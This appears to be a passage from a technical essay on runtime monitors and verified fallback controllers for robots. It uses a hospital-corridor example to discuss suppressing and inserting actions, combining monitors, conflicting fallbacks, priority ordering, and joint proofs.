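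Monitors that can alter commands are more powerful than monitors that can only stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can insert actions and hold actions back. Such a monitor can let the program continue as if its actions had been carried out, while storing them until the series is complete and valid. For example, it could store a robot's changes to a patient's medication record until the robot has also entered the name of the doctor who ordered them. A monitor that could only stop the program would have to either allow an unfinished change or forbid all changes.

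With this technique, a monitor can enforce what the paper calls *infinite renewal properties*, in which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it reaches an acceptable point infinitely often. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties. "Every door the robot opens is eventually closed" is not one of them if there are several doors. A robot that always opens the next door before closing the last one obeys the rule, but some door is always open, so a monitor that holds back the robot's actions until all doors are closed would hold them back forever.

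Holding actions back works less well for movements than for records. Ligatti and colleagues mention that a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply, and that some actions have a different effect if they happen later. Both limits apply to a robot's hand. A module that closes the hand around a glass needs the real reading from the pressure sensor before it can continue, and a push that comes three seconds late may hit somebody else. Inserting actions is probably more useful for robots, because it lets the monitor brake, retreat or call a nurse.

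### Two correct fallbacks

Monitors that only stop a program are easy to combine. Schneider shows that several of them running together enforce all their rules, because stopping earlier never breaks a safety property. As with vetoes, the robot may end up doing nothing. Monitors that can insert actions are harder to combine, because one monitor's action may break another's rule.

Suppose a visitor in a hospital corridor is hitting a nurse and starts swinging at the robot. The self-defence module has a verified fallback that keeps the robot at least 1 metre from an attacker by retreating to the end of the corridor. The ethical layer has a verified fallback that keeps the robot within 2 metres of an injured person by driving to the nurse's side. Each fallback is correct when it alone controls the robot.

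While the visitor stands next to the nurse, the robot can satisfy both rules by staying between 1 and 2 metres away, but neither fallback stops it there. The self-defence module makes the robot retreat until the ethical layer makes it approach again, and the cycle repeats. At 1 metre per second the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop, so the self-defence module must take over at 1.45 metres and the ethical layer at 1.55 metres. At 1.1 metres per second it needs about 0.52 metres, so both fallbacks are triggered at the same time in the middle of the range.

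The delivery robot's fallback needed up to 12.45 seconds of uninterrupted control to return to its path. A second fallback that took over after three seconds would make the proof of the first one useless. Jäger and colleagues suggest giving a robot several fallbacks for different situations, which would make such interruptions possible.

The simplest solution is to give the modules a fixed order of priority. If the ethical layer ranks first, its proof still holds, provided that the layer can recover from every state in which it interrupts the self-defence module. But the robot may then stay within the visitor's reach, so the self-defence module's guarantee holds only while the ethical layer is inactive. The hospital may accept this because damage to a robot is easier to repair than an injury to a nurse.

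The alternative is a joint proof, which requires the engineers to find commands that keep satisfying both rules at once. Here they could make the robot stand 1.5 metres away and call for help, which neither original fallback would do. This works only while the visitor stays near the nurse. If he walks more than 1 metre from her towards the robot, every position at least 1 metre from him on the robot's side of the corridor is more than 2 metres from her. The engineers need a priority for at least that case.

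*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a method for such joint proofs. It gives components their own fallbacks and derives each switching rule from the component's contract, which includes assumptions about the component's surroundings. If the contracts hold, the system-wide properties that follow from them also hold. In the corridor example, the self-defence module's contract would have to assume that no other module interrupts a retreat. The ethical layer breaks that assumption, so the engineers could discover the conflict before installing both.

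Engineers could also put both rules into one barrier-function shield, which would search for a command that satisfies both. They would still have to decide what the shield should do when no such command exists. Agarwal and Raghunathan's current shield then records the problem and carries out the policy's original command. In the corridor, the untrusted module would therefore regain control of the motors just when the two safety rules conflicted.
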